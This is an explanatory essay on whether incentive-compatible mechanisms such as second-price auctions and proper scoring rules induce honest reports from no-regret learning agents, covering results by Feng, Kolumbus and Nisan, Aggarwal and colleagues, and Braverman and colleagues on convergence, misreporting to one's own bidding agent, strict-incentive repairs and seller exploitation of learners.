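# Do truthfulness guarantees from mechanism design hold for agents produced by learning?

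## What a truthfulness guarantee says, and what a learning agent does

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for participants who hold private information. According to the Nobel Prize's *Press release* for the 2007 economics award, Leonid Hurwicz began the theory, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson developed it further, and it has helped economists find efficient trading mechanisms, regulation schemes and voting procedures. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' reports into outcomes and payments or scores. Examples include an auction, which turns bids into a winner and a price, and a scheme that scores weather forecasters.

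Only the bidder knows what the item is worth to it, and only the forecaster knows what it believes, so the designer has to rely on their reports. If a false report earns more, the designer should expect false reports. Many of the field's best-known mechanisms therefore set payments so that an honest report earns at least as much as any other. Economists call such mechanisms incentive compatible, or truthful.

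This guarantee is about payoffs, so it predicts behaviour only if participants work out which report gives them the highest payoff and then make it. Many participants today don't do this. Online advertising platforms offer tools that bid on an advertiser's behalf and learn from one auction to the next. These tools are the motivation for *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024), which studies what happens in truthful auctions when the bidders are algorithms.

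### Best responses and incentive compatibility

A best response is an action that earns a participant the most, given what everyone else does. In a Nash equilibrium, every participant plays a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing only their own action.

Incentive compatibility comes in two strengths. Under the dominant-strategy version, honest reporting is a best response whatever the others report. Take an auction for one item, and write *v* for a bidder's value, *b* for a bid it might make, *b′* for the rival's bid, *x* for the bidder's chance of getting the item and *p* for its payment. Aggarwal and colleagues' condition for a truthful auction is then

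*v · x(v, b′) − p(v, b′) ≥ v · x(b, b′) − p(b, b′)*

for every value, every alternative bid and every rival bid. The left side is the profit from bidding one's value and the right side is the profit from bidding something else. The equilibrium version is weaker: honesty is a best response when the others are honest too. If they are not, the guarantee lapses.

Because the formula uses "≥", a dishonest bid may do exactly as well as the honest one. A mechanism is *strictly* incentive compatible when every dishonest report gives a strictly lower payoff than the honest one, so that "≥" becomes ">" for every bid other than *v*. Textbook reasoning usually doesn't need the strict version, because a participant who is indifferent may as well tell the truth.

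The revelation principle is a standard argument for concentrating on truthful mechanisms. If participants in a mechanism play an equilibrium, the designer can build their equilibrium strategies into the rules and ask for honest reports instead, with the same outcome. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), this lets the designer assume good behaviour and put the whole burden on the rules. But the argument assumes that participants play an equilibrium, which is in doubt for learning agents.

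### An auction, a forecast and a pair of graders

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Garrido-Merchán shows by cases why honesty is a dominant strategy. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10 and the best rival bid is 7. Bidding 10 wins at a price of 7, for a profit of 3. Bidding 12 gives the same result, and bidding 5 loses the item and the profit. Suppose instead that the bidder values the item at 5 and the rival bid is still 7. Bidding 5 loses and earns zero, while bidding 8 wins at a price of 7, for a loss of 2. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, so it does best by winning exactly when the price is below its value. An honest bid does that without any knowledge of the rival.

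A proper scoring rule plays a similar role for probability forecasts, because a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its actual belief. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who reports probability *q* scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and 1 − *q*² if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes that rain has a 0.7 chance, its expected score is 0.79 − (*q* − 0.7)², which is highest only at *q* = 0.7. Reporting 0.5 gives an expected score of 0.75, and claiming certainty gives 0.70. This result depends on the shape of the rule. If the forecaster's score were simply the probability it had put on whatever happened, its expected score would be 0.3 + 0.4*q*, and it would do best to claim certainty every time. The quadratic rule is strictly incentive compatible, and because the forecaster is the only participant, this doesn't depend on anyone else's report.

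When nobody can check the answer, the designer can score a report by comparing it with another participant's, a method called peer prediction. The crudest form pays two graders 1 each if they agree and 0 if they don't. Suppose half the essays in a pile are good, and each grader's private impression is right nine times in ten. Two honest graders then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A grader who reports the opposite of its impression while its peer stays honest agrees only 18% of the time, so honesty is a strict equilibrium. But if both graders call every essay good without reading it, they always agree and earn 1 instead of an average of 0.82. Neither gains by deviating from this, so it is also an equilibrium. It is called uninformative because the reports don't depend on what the graders observed. Honesty can also stop being an equilibrium when most essays are good. If 95% were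 good, a grader with a bad impression of an essay would put only about a 0.36 chance on its peer sharing that impression, and would do better to report the essay as good.

### Why ties matter

The second-price auction has the strongest guarantee of the three in one respect, since honesty is best whatever the rival bids, but many other bids often earn the same payoff. Suppose a bidder with value 0.5 faces a rival bid of 0.8. Any bid above 0.8 wins at a price of 0.8, for a loss of 0.3, while any bid below 0.8 loses the auction and earns zero. If bids move in steps of 0.01, all 80 bids from 0 to 0.79 are best responses, including the honest bid of 0.5.

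A bid of 0.5 differs from a bid of 0.1 in what it would earn against *other* rival bids. If the rival had bid 0.3, a bid of 0.5 would have made a profit of 0.2 and a bid of 0.1 would have won nothing. Game theorists say that honesty weakly dominates, meaning that it never does worse than the alternative and sometimes does better. This gives bidders a good reason to bid 0.5 if they think through what the rival might do, but not if they only look at what they earn while the rival bids 0.8.

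Ties also create more equilibria. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two bidders whose values are 1.0 and 0.5. Honest bidding is an equilibrium with a price of 0.5. Any pair of bids between 0.5 and 1.0 is also an equilibrium if the high-value bidder bids more, so the price can rise almost to 1.0. The price can also fall below 0.5. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) describes "low-revenue equilibria", in which the high-value bidder bids anything above the low value and the low-value bidder bids anything below it. If the low-value bidder bids zero, the seller gets nothing. The same truthful mechanism can therefore have equilibrium prices from zero to nearly the high-value bidder's full value.

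The second-price auction is typical in this respect. Saijo, Cason and Sjostrom (2003) report in *Secure Implementation Experiments* that almost all mechanisms in which honesty is a dominant strategy have a continuum of Nash equilibria, and that the Nash equilibria coincide with the dominant-strategy equilibria in only a subset of these mechanisms.

### What a learner does instead

A learning agent plays the same game over many rounds and adjusts its strategy based on what it has earned. It doesn't have to be given the rules. Feng and colleagues, for instance, study bidding algorithms that may not be told which auction format the seller uses.

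The usual yardstick for such an agent is regret, the gap between what it earned and what the best single fixed action would have earned against the same history. Over *T* rounds, with *u(a, t)* for what action *a* would have earned in round *t* and *a(t)* for the action actually played,

*Regret(T) = max over a of Σ u(a, t) − Σ u(a(t), t)*.

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round goes to zero as *T* grows, for any history. When the agent's value changes from round to round, *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) instead compares the agent with the best fixed rule that assigns one bid to each value.

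A bidder's results can meet this standard even if it never bids honestly. Suppose the bidder with value 0.5 bids 0.1 for 1,000 rounds, while the rival bids 0.3 in the first ten rounds and 0.8 in the rest. An honest bid would have earned 0.2 in each of the first ten rounds and nothing after that, so total regret is 2, or 0.002 per round, and the average keeps falling as the game goes on. A bidder that always bid 0.1 would still not be a no-regret learner, because a no-regret learner must meet the standard against every rival, and this one would fail against a rival that kept bidding 0.3.

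Results about learning in auctions often need a narrower class of learners. Braverman and colleagues coined the term "mean-based" for a learner that almost never plays an action whose past total payoff is clearly below another's. An algorithm is γ-mean-based if, whenever one action's total trails another's by more than γ*T*, it plays the trailing action with probability at most γ. It is mean-based if γ can shrink to zero as *T* grows. With 10,000 rounds and γ = 0.01, an action more than 100 units behind has at most a 1% chance of being played. Several standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based, but not every mean-based algorithm is no-regret. For example, an agent that always plays the action with the highest total so far is mean-based, but it can have large regret if the lead keeps changing.

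Multiplicative weights is the workhorse example, and it is both mean-based and no-regret. It starts with a weight of 1 on every action. After each round it multiplies each action's weight by exp(η*u*), where *u* is what the action earned or would have earned and η is a small number called the learning rate. It then picks actions in proportion to their weights. If *U(a)* is the total that action *a* would have earned so far, the chance of playing it next is

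*P(a) = exp(η · U(a)) / Σ exp(η · U(b))*,

where the sum runs over all actions *b*. Aggarwal and colleagues set η to the square root of log(*K*)/*T* for *K* possible bids. With 100 bids and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.021.

Suppose again that the rival bids 0.3 for ten rounds and 0.8 from then on. After the first ten rounds, the honest bid has a total of 2 and a bid of 0.1 has a total of 0, so the algorithm is exp(0.043) times as likely to play the honest bid, an advantage of about 4%. For the remaining 9,990 rounds the two bids tie at zero, and the advantage stays at 4%. Bids above 0.8 lose 0.3 in each of those rounds, so their weights shrink to almost nothing. Learning therefore eliminates bids that do worse on the history it encounters, but not those that would have done worse only against some other rival.

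Strictness helps, but how much depends on the size of the gap between the honest report's payoff and a misreport's. Suppose the same algorithm faces the quadratic scoring rule, with rain on 70% of days and no information to tell one day from another. Reporting that rain is certain scores 0.09 less per day on average than the honest report of 0.7. After 10,000 days the gap is about 900 units, and the algorithm almost never makes that report. Reporting 0.69 scores only 0.0001 less per day, or about one unit in total, so the algorithm still plays it almost as often as 0.7. The learner therefore ends up near honesty but not exactly at it, even though the rule has no ties. Aggarwal and colleagues track this margin explicitly as the smallest amount a bidder gains by bidding its value instead of something else.

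Single outcomes can also mislead. On a day when it rains, a report that rain is certain scores 1 and the honest report scores 0.91, even though the honest report scores higher on average. Policy gradient is a training method that samples a model's outputs and shifts its parameters to make the better-rewarded ones more likely. It can be misled in the same way, because it also learns from the rewards of outputs the model has produced.

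### Where no-regret play leads

In any game where every participant is a no-regret learner, their joint play, averaged over time, approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint pattern of play in which no one would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Participants' actions may be correlated, as if they all watched the same signal.

The proof treats the record of which action combinations occurred in each round as a probability distribution over combinations. A participant's average regret then equals what it would gain, on that distribution, by switching to its best fixed action. If nobody's average regret exceeds ε, nobody can gain more than ε by such a switch, so the distribution is by definition an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. *Equilibria in Auctions With Ad Types* (2021) uses the result in this form to measure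 how auctions perform with learning bidders.

This doesn't narrow things down very much. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and so is any mixture of them, so the set still contains all the dishonest equilibria of the second-price auction. For example, bidders with values 1.0 and 0.5, as before, could alternate between the bid pairs (1.0, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.4). The high bidder always wins and could not have got a better price with any fixed bid, while the low bidder always loses and could not have made a profit with one. Both therefore have zero regret, but the low bidder never reports its value, and the average price is 0.25 instead of the 0.5 that honest bidding would have produced.

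Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, call the space of coarse correlated equilibria "quite wide" and add that for every such equilibrium, some regret-minimizing algorithms converge to it. Each algorithm follows a schedule, fixed beforehand, whose average approaches the chosen equilibrium, and switches to an ordinary no-regret method if the other algorithm departs from the schedule. These algorithms are contrived, and nobody would expect to find them in an ad auction, but they show that having no regret does not by itself imply that bidders are honest. That conclusion requires further assumptions about the learning rule, the mechanism or the setting.

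Three questions need evidence, and one is whether learning settles at all. The general result concerns average play, which can converge even when the agents' current strategies do not. Garrido-Merchán ran two multiplicative-weights learners against each other at rock-paper-scissors, starting close to the equilibrium of one third each. After 2,000 rounds, one player's probability of choosing rock had drifted from 0.40 to 0.138 and the pair were moving away from equilibrium, although their time-averaged play still converged. A designer who deploys the latest version of an agent gets its current behaviour, and its past average is a poor guide to that.

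Even if learning settles, it may not settle on honesty. Feng and colleagues asked whether bidding dynamics reach an equilibrium and, if so, which one. The second question matters even under the strongest truthfulness guarantee, because there can be ties and other equilibria. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that learning bidders in a second-price auction can end up with the lower bidder underbidding.

Someone who knows the learning rule may be able to profit from it. Regret is calculated with the history held fixed, so it leaves out how a bid today might change the terms offered tomorrow. Braverman and colleagues asked what a seller should do if it knows that its buyer learns by keeping regret low. A user who can predict how the algorithms will respond to one another may also gain by lying to their own bidding agent about what the item is worth.

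## Theorems on truthful auctions: when learning bidders come to bid their values

Whether a learner in a second-price auction comes to bid its value depends on how often that bid would have earned more than a lower one. For a bidder with value *v*, bidding *v* earns more than bidding a lower amount *b* only when the highest rival bid falls between *b* and *v*. If the highest rival bid is uniform between 0 and 1, this happens with probability *v* − *b*, and bidding *v* then earns (*v* − *b*)/2 more on average. Underbidding by *d* therefore costs an average of *d*²/2 per round, or 0.02 when *d* = 0.2. If the rival always bids above *v*, underbidding costs nothing. Theorems about learning in truthful auctions reach different conclusions mainly because they differ in what they assume about how often the losing bidder faces rival bids below its value.

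### Values that change every round

The most favourable result comes from Feng and colleagues, who assume every bidder draws a new value in each round. Values and bids lie on a grid of *H* levels from 1/*H* to 1. Each bidder uses a mean-based learner that keeps, for each value it might have, a running total of what each bid would have earned. Each bidder bids at random for the first *T₀* rounds, regardless of its value, before it starts using these totals.

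After this exploration phase, in any round *t*, each bidder bids exactly its value with probability at least

*1 − Hγ(t) − 4 · exp(−τ²T₀ / 32n²H²)*.

Here *n* is the number of bidders, and *γ(t)* is the mean-based parameter, which shrinks to zero over time. *τ* is a lower bound on the chance that the highest rival value lands on any given grid point. The theorem requires *τ* to be above zero, so that every bidder sometimes faces competition at every level. It covers what bidders do in each round, while the general results on no-regret learning cover only their average behaviour.

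The proof starts with the exploration phase, when rivals bid at random. The highest rival bid sometimes lands where an honest bid earns more than a given dishonest one, so the honest bid builds up a lead. Once this lead is large enough for every bidder, they all mostly bid their values. The highest rival bid is then usually the highest rival *value*, which is also random, so the honest bid keeps earning more.

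The truthful bid needs a larger and larger lead to sway a mean-based learner as time passes, because the threshold *γ(t)* · *t* keeps growing. Feng and colleagues divide the later rounds into blocks, each ending at least twice as late as the one before, and show by induction that the lead grows fast enough from block to block. The second-price rule helps because it makes truthful bidding weakly dominant, so the lead can't shrink.

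The exploration phase in the theorem can be very long. With two bidders, ten bid levels and uniform values, *τ* is 0.1, and the last term of the formula falls to 1% only when *T₀* reaches about 7.7 million rounds. This is probably because the bound is loose, not because the learners are slow. Feng and colleagues ran simulations with ten bid levels and a simple learner that always explored at least 5% of the time, and they report much faster convergence than the theory predicts. They also proved that bidders learn to bid their values in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which extends the second-price rule to several ad slots. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, they showed that two bidders with uniform values learn to bid about half their value, which matches the standard equilibrium.

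### Values that stay fixed

Kolumbus and Nisan studied a seemingly easier case, in which one bidder values the item at 1 and the other at 0.5 in every round. Both use multiplicative weights from the start, without an exploration phase. In their simulation, the high-value bidder wins almost every auction, as it would under honest bidding, but the average price is only about 0.27 instead of 0.5, so the seller loses almost half its revenue to the winner.

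As the number of rounds grows, the high bidder's algorithm provably comes to bid uniformly between the two bidders' values, while the low bidder's algorithm keeps making every bid from zero up to its value with positive probability.

To see why, suppose bids move in steps of 0.01, so that the low bidder has 51 possible bids from 0 to 0.50. Bidding its true value of 0.50 never earns it less than another bid would, so multiplicative weights never reduces that bid's probability, and the low bidder bids 0.50 with probability at least 1/51 in each round. Whenever it does, the high bidder loses if it bids below 0.50 and earns a profit of 0.5 if it bids above. The high bidder's chance of bidding too low therefore shrinks geometrically, and the expected number of rounds in which it bids too low stays bounded for a given learning rate.

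The low bidder can learn only from those rounds. After them, all 51 of its bids earn a payoff of zero, so their relative weights stop changing. The few early wins slightly favoured higher bids, which is why the average price is 0.27 rather than the 0.25 that uniform bids between 0 and 0.5 would give.

Kolumbus and Nisan found the same pattern in simulations of another standard learner, "follow the perturbed leader", which adds random noise to each bid's total past payoff and plays the bid with the highest result. They also found it in the generalized second-price auction, which resembles the auctions that search engines use for ad slots. For mean-based learners in general, they proved the weaker result that if play converges, the bidder with the higher value always wins, but this does not determine the price.

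Unlike in Feng and colleagues' setting, the values here are fixed and there is no exploration phase. Kolumbus and Nisan point to the missing exploration phase, while Aggarwal and colleagues put more weight on the fixed values. Both explanations seem correct but incomplete. During an exploration phase, the low bidder faces random rival bids, so its honest bid earns 0.02 more per round than a bid of 0.3. If the phase is long enough, a multiplicative-weights bidder will be close to honest when it ends, and the ties that follow will keep it there. When values change, a bidder that lost the last round may have the higher value in the next one, so it keeps getting evidence that favors honest bidding. Feng and colleagues' proof uses both the exploration phase and changing values, but it doesn't show that learners with changing values would fail without the exploration phase.

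Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the main factor is whether the ranking of the bidders is stable. They defend fixed values as a model of online advertising, where many auctions happen every second and an advertiser's value may not change for a day or a week. But a real ad auction can have many participants whose values differ from one auction to the next. Kolumbus and Nisan accept that this should make the seller's loss smaller than in their simulations, although they think it "far from clear" that the loss is small.

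### Lying to one's own bidding agent

Low prices give users a reason to misreport their values to their own agents. Suppose a user values the item at 0.4 and a rival has reported 0.5 to its own agent. If the user reports 0.4, the user's agent always loses and the user earns nothing. If the user reports 1, the agent becomes the high bidder and wins almost every auction, even though the rival values the item more. The average price is about 0.27, so the user makes a profit of about 0.13 per round.

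Kolumbus and Nisan simulated this case over 50,000 auctions and found that the more the user overstates their value, the more they profit. An agent with a very high reported value almost never bids below the rival's value, even early on. The rival's agent therefore has hardly any early wins to learn from, so its bids stay close to uniform and the price stays close to half the value the rival reported.

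Kolumbus and Nisan call the game between users a meta-game. Each user chooses a value to report to their agent, and their payoff is what they truly earn from the agents' long-run play. For the second-price auction, the meta-game has many equilibria, and in all of them one user exaggerates their value as much as possible. The other user loses anyway, so they can report anything below a ceiling that is less than twice the first user's true value. The seller's revenue is about half of this losing report, so Kolumbus and Nisan don't predict it. Truthful reporting is therefore no longer a dominant strategy when people bid through learning agents, although it is when they bid directly.

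### First-price auctions

A first-price auction isn't truthful, since a bidder who bids its full value can never make a profit. But Kolumbus and Nisan proved that if two mean-based no-regret learners bid in one and their play converges, the bidder with the higher value almost always wins and pays approximately the lower value, as it would if both bid honestly in a second-price auction. When two users delegate their bidding to such learners, neither can therefore gain by misreporting its value to its own agent, apart from an amount that vanishes over time.

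The result depends on the winner of a first-price auction paying its own bid. If the low-value bidder starts to bid 0.2 when its value is 0.5, the high-value bidder does best to bid just above 0.2, since anything higher wastes money. The low-value bidder can then win at a profit by bidding a little more, so the competition starts again and ends only when the price is close to 0.5.

Low regret alone would not be enough for this. For example, suppose two bidders in a first-price auction both have a value of 1 and spend a quarter of their rounds on each of the bid pairs (0, 0), (0.46, 0.46), (0.64, 0.64) and (0.73, 0.73), with ties broken by coin toss. Each earns about 0.271 per round. The best fixed bid on a 0.01 grid would earn about 0.265, so neither has any regret. Yet the average price is about 0.46, while honest bidding in a second-price auction would have given a price of 1.

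Mean-based learners can't stay in this pattern. A bid of 0.01 earns as much as a bid of 0 when the rival bids 0.46 or more, and almost twice as much when the rival bids 0. The zero bid's total therefore falls further behind, and the learner drops it. Kolumbus and Nisan show that mean-based learners can converge only to a co-undominated coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no bidder uses a bid when another would do at least as well against every bid the rival uses and better against some. In a first-price auction, all such equilibria have prices near the lower value. In a second-price auction, the lower-value bidder can still bid below value, because those bids earn the same as a truthful bid against every bid the rival uses.

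The assumption that play converges is a significant limitation of Kolumbus and Nisan's theorem. Based on their simulations, they conjecture that the result holds for multiplicative weights without it. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (2026), which studies bidders that use online gradient ascent, describes the theorem as a partial result. According to its survey of earlier work, no one had previously proved that simple no-regret learning leads to the second-price outcome in first-price auctions.

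One way around the gap is to require that learners have no swap regret. Such a learner could not have gained by replacing every use of one bid with some other bid, while ordinary regret only considers a single bid for all rounds. The average play of no-swap-regret learners approaches a smaller set of outcomes, the correlated equilibria, and Kolumbus and Nisan point out that in a first-price auction with fixed values all of these give the second-price outcome. However, *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* notes that algorithms with this guarantee are often too intricate, because they solve a fixed-point problem or average over several timescales. In simulations with random values over 10,000 rounds in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (2026), average bids came very close to the equilibrium that auction theory predicts for that setting.

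*Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends Kolumbus and Nisan's convergence result to auctions with a reserve price (the lowest price the seller will accept) and to bidders who differ in how much they care about payments. The winning bid then approaches the higher of the reserve price and the second-highest value, unless the bidder with the higher value doesn't care what it pays and so has no reason to lower its bid.

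### Two ad slots

First-price auctions can earn the seller little when there is more than one item to sell. Kolumbus and Nisan analysed a generalized first-price auction with two ad slots, where the top slot gets 1 click per round and the bottom slot gets 0.5. The higher bidder takes the top slot, the other bidder takes the bottom one, and each pays its own bid per click. If both bidders value a click at 1, the slots are worth 1.5 in total each round. In the Nash equilibrium, each bidder independently picks a random bid between 0 and 0.5. Each bidder earns 0.5 on average, which leaves 0.5, or 33% of the total, for the auctioneer.

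Multiplicative-weights agents don't play this way, even when their users report honestly. Their bids rise together in small steps, because each agent does best by bidding slightly more than the other. When bids reach 0.5, paying that price for the top slot is no better than getting the bottom slot for free, so one agent drops its bid to zero and the bids start rising again. Each user earns about 0.52, and the auctioneer's share falls slightly, to 31%.

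The auctioneer loses much more when users choose their reports strategically. In equilibrium, one user reports the highest value it can and the other reports about 0.54. The agent with the high report doesn't need to bid more than half of 0.54, and its average bid is about 0.17. The agent with the low report almost always bids zero and takes the bottom slot for free. The users earn 5/6 and 1/2, together 89% of the total, which leaves 11% for the auctioneer. Each user would rather be the one who exaggerates, but if both exaggerate, both lose money.

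These figures are less certain than the theorems. Kolumbus and Nisan found a formula that fits the agents' simulated bids and used it to calculate the equilibrium of the meta-game. Payoffs in further simulations matched the formula well, but they did not prove that multiplicative weights must behave this way.

### Manipulation in other games

Users may also gain by misleading their own agents in games other than auctions. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) analysed games in which any pair of no-regret learners ends up, on average, at the game's only equilibrium. Ties and multiple equilibria can't explain a gain in these games, so it must have another cause.

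In one example, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output. Each has a cost of 1/2 per unit. If both report this cost to their agents, each agent produces 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. If one firm instead reports a cost of 3/8, its agent produces 1/4, which is too much given the firm's true cost, but the other agent responds by cutting output to 1/8. The lying firm's profit rises to 1/32. The other firm has the same incentive to lie, and in the equilibrium of the meta-game both report 2/5 and produce 1/5. Each then earns only 1/50, while buyers benefit from the lower price.

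Even a player with a dominant strategy can gain by misreporting. Kolumbus and Nisan describe a two-player game in which one user's dominant action earns it 2 when both users report honestly. By overstating its payoff from the dominated action, the user can make its agent play that action, and the other agent responds by changing its play. When both users misreport, they can earn almost 3 and almost 4, and both do better than under honesty. Misreporting lets a user act as if it had committed to a strategy before the other user moved. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a player with a dominant strategy has a reason to misreport whenever such commitment would lead to a different outcome from the honest equilibrium, as long as the agent accepts a wide enough range of reports.

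Lying doesn't always change what users earn. In a class of games similar to matching pennies, in which one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, each user can gain by lying if the other is honest. But once both have settled on their best lies, they earn exactly what they would have earned by being honest. In some other games, users can't profit by lying. In the two-firm market, for example, honest reports are an equilibrium if one of the firms would produce nothing anyway.

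In all the cases where misreporting is profitable, the user's report changes how the *other* agent behaves, and regret does not measure this effect. So an auction can protect honest reporting to agents if each rival agent ends up playing the same way whatever the user reports.

### Relative learning rates

Aggarwal and colleagues looked for auctions with that property. They first extended Kolumbus and Nisan's negative result from the second-price auction to all truthful auctions that use no randomness and in which the winner profits when bidding is honest. In doing so, they found that the outcome depends on which bidder learns faster.

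Write *η_W* for the winner's learning rate and *η_L* for the loser's. The winner needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/*η_W* to stop making bids that are too low. Over those rounds the loser's honest bid builds up a lead, which is also proportional to 1/*η_W*. Under multiplicative weights, the loser's final odds of making the honest bid instead of some lower one are therefore roughly

*exp(c · η_L / η_W)*,

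where *c* depends on the auction and the bid grid. If the two rates are equal, these odds are the same after a million rounds as after a thousand, and the loser goes on underbidding. If the winner's rate is 1/√*T* and the loser's is 1/*T*^(1/4), the ratio of the rates is *T*^(1/4). That is about 32 for a million rounds, and it grows without limit, so in a second-price auction the loser does become honest.

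This doesn't help the seller much, because the seller doesn't choose the learning rates. If both values come from the same distribution and the users fix their rates beforehand, there is at least an even chance that the eventual loser is not the faster learner. Roger Myerson showed in 1981 that, with fully rational bidders, a second-price auction with a suitable reserve price earns the seller as much as any auction can. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that with learning bidders and uniformly distributed values, this auction falls short of that benchmark by an amount that doesn't disappear as the game gets longer.

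### Strict incentives as a repair

The remedy is to make every dishonest bid reduce the bidder's expected payoff in every round. Suppose that in 5% of rounds, chosen at random, the auctioneer offers the item to the low-value bidder alone at a random price between 0 and 1. The bidder buys the item at that price if its bid is at least as high. A bidder with value 0.5 that bids 0.3 misses the profitable offers between 0.3 and 0.5. This costs it 0.2²/2 = 0.02 per offer on average, or 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 per round, whatever the rival does. If the auctioneer does the same for the high-value bidder in another 5% of rounds, the auction becomes strictly incentive compatible.

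A loss of 0.001 per round gives the honest bid a lead of at least 1,000 over a million rounds. With 100 possible bids and the learning rate that Aggarwal and colleagues use, this makes the honest bid about nine times as likely as the bid of 0.3. It is only about 24% more likely after 10,000 rounds, but around two billion times as likely after 100 million. Small lies take much longer to disappear, as with the quadratic scoring rule. Even after 100 million rounds, the random offers alone would make the honest bid only about 5% more likely than a bid of 0.49.

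The "staircase auction" that Aggarwal and colleagues use for this purpose works in the same way. It picks one of the two bidders at random, gives it the item with probability equal to its bid, and charges a payment that makes honest bidding optimal. They prove that any truthful auction becomes strictly incentive compatible when the auctioneer runs an auction like this one in a small random share of rounds, and that mean-based learners then converge to honest bidding whatever their learning rates. The proof is short. If every dishonest bid earns at least *g* less per round than the honest bid, the honest bid's total payoff exceeds every other bid's by more than *γT* after about *γT*/*g* rounds. A mean-based learner, by definition, then makes each dishonest bid with probability at most *γ*. Since *γ* goes to zero as the game gets longer, so does the total probability of a dishonest bid. The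 share of random rounds can also shrink towards zero, so the modified auction can be arbitrarily close to the original.

This also leaves users with only a vanishing incentive to lie to their own agents. Each agent learns to bid the value its user reported, regardless of what the other users reported, so a lie no longer changes how rival agents behave. In the two-player game above, by contrast, only one player had a dominant strategy, and the other's best action depended on what its opponent did.

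### What the repair costs the seller

Random offers are inefficient. In the example above, half of the offers to the low-value bidder are priced above 0.5, so the item stays unsold, and in the other half the item goes to the bidder who values it less. With values of 1 and 0.5 and honest bids, the seller's average revenue is about 0.48 per round instead of the ideal 0.50, but this is still far better than the 0.27 from the unmodified auction with multiplicative-weights bidders.

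Aggarwal and colleagues measure how much less revenue the seller earns over *T* rounds than a second-price auction with honest bidders would bring in. Suppose the seller uses the same auction throughout, with a share *q* of the rounds random. With learning rates of about 1/√*T*, bidders take on the order of √*T*/*q* rounds to become honest, and the seller may lose revenue in each of them. The random rounds after that cost the seller an amount proportional to *qT*. Since a larger *q* shortens the learning period but adds random rounds, the total loss is smallest at an intermediate value. The sum √*T*/*q* + *qT* is minimized at *q* = *T*^(−1/4), where it is on the order of *T*^(3/4). Aggarwal and colleagues prove that no single truthful auction can achieve a loss of lower order.

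The seller can do better by changing the rules once. It runs a strictly incentive-compatible auction for a number of rounds on the order of √*T*, then switches to the second-price auction for the rest. Its loss is then on the order of √*T*, and again no schedule of truthful auctions improves on that order against multiplicative-weights learners with rates of 1/√*T*. After the switch, the losing bidder stops getting useful feedback, as in Kolumbus and Nisan's setting, but by then it is already bidding its value when its weights freeze. The seller has to fix the time of the switch in advance, because if the timing depended on the bids, a bidder might gain by influencing it, and the auction would no longer be truthful.

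Ignoring constants, the loss over one million rounds is about 32,000 with a single auction and 1,000 with the switch. But the constants matter, because they depend on the number of bid levels. For the staircase auction, the bound on the loss is on the order of √*T* times the square of that number. With 100 levels, the bound exceeds *T*, and so guarantees nothing, until the game has lasted about 100 million rounds. The actual loss may be much smaller, since the errors that take longest to disappear are underbids of a cent or two, which hardly affect the price.

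### Assumptions behind the results

Kolumbus and Nisan's auction theorems and most of Aggarwal and colleagues' analysis cover two bidders with fixed values. Aggarwal and colleagues also assume full feedback, meaning that after each round a bidder learns what every possible bid would have earned. They state their convergence result for strictly incentive-compatible auctions for any number of bidders, but learning takes longer with *n* bidders because each gets only one in *n* of the random offers. The result also holds, again more slowly, for mean-based learners that see only the payoff of the bid they made. Feng and colleagues' theorem allows any number of bidders and any kind of feedback. None of these theorems covers Q-learning bidders, which use a different update rule.

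Kolumbus and Nisan, like Aggarwal and colleagues, also rule out bids above a bidder's value. This restriction matters even though overbidding is never better than honesty in a truthful auction. Aggarwal and colleagues note that without it, when values change every round, an auctioneer who is free to use non-truthful rules can extract the bidders' entire surplus. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) defines *strategically robust* learners as those from which no choice of auction rules can extract more than Myerson's optimal revenue, up to an amount that becomes negligible per round.

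## Theorems on exploitation: what a seller can take from a buyer that learns

The convergence theorems above mostly restrict the seller to truthful auctions. A seller that knows how its buyer learns can earn more with other rules, because good deals early on can keep the buyer accepting bad ones later.

In a simplified example, a buyer values an item at 1 in every round. It can stay out of the auction and earn nothing, or bid high and always win. The seller gives the item away for the first *T*/2 rounds and charges 2 for it in the rest. Bidding high earns 1 per round in the first half and loses 1 per round in the second, so its total payoff rises to *T*/2 and returns to zero only in the last round. A mean-based learner chooses actions by their total payoffs so far, so it keeps bidding high almost to the end. It pays about *T* altogether, which is the full value of the items to it. It still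 has no regret, because staying out would also have earned zero.

This works even in a game of 10,000 rounds. A buyer that uses multiplicative weights with the learning rate given earlier stays out in only about 83 of the 5,000 expensive rounds, and the seller collects about 9,830 of a possible 10,000.

However, this seller didn't need the trick. It knows the buyer's value is 1, so it could have collected almost the full value by charging just under 1 in every round. The trick brings in extra money only when the seller doesn't know the value.

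### When the seller doesn't know the buyer's value

Braverman and colleagues study a seller that faces one buyer, whose value changes at random from round to round. The seller knows the distribution of values but not the buyer's current value. Before the game starts, the seller fixes what each bid will win and cost in every round, and the cost can't exceed the bid. The buyer finds out the terms only after bidding, and it keeps a separate set of running totals for each value it might have. They point out that search engines generally don't publish their reserve price formulas, so even an advertiser bidding alone on a keyword may face a price that changes over time.

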